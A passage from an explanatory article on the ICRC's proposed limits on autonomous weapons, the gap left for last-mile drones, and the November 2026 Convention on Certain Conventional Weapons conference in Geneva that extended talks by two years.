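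Timing is part of the ICRC's case. It considers the 1868 ban on exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers especially successful because states agreed on them before anyone had used the weapons in battle. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most did not decide to ban anti-personnel mines altogether until 1997, after the mines had harmed many civilians.

The proposal would leave a large gap even if every state accepted it. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon isn't autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has chosen. The treaty would therefore probably not cover last-mile drones or remote-controlled robots. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect a soldier who raised his hands in the last seconds of a last-mile drone attack, even though software would be flying the drone.

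In November 2026, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, repeated that the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, she calls for a treaty with red lines. According to Qubit, her red lines include machines targeting human beings.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

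States discussed possible rules for autonomous weapons from 16 to 20 November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged states to negotiate a new protocol within one year. One of them, Stop Killer Robots, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

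Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries were in favour and that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

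In earlier talks, the United States and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. That law applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify how reliably they must recognise surrender. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes the two countries' position to wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), however, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, even though it is building armed robots as fast as it can.

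After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month earlier.

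The conference reports mention no agreement on surrender or on weapons that target people. If the expert group recommends a ban on such weapons in 2028, any one of the 128 member states could still block it.
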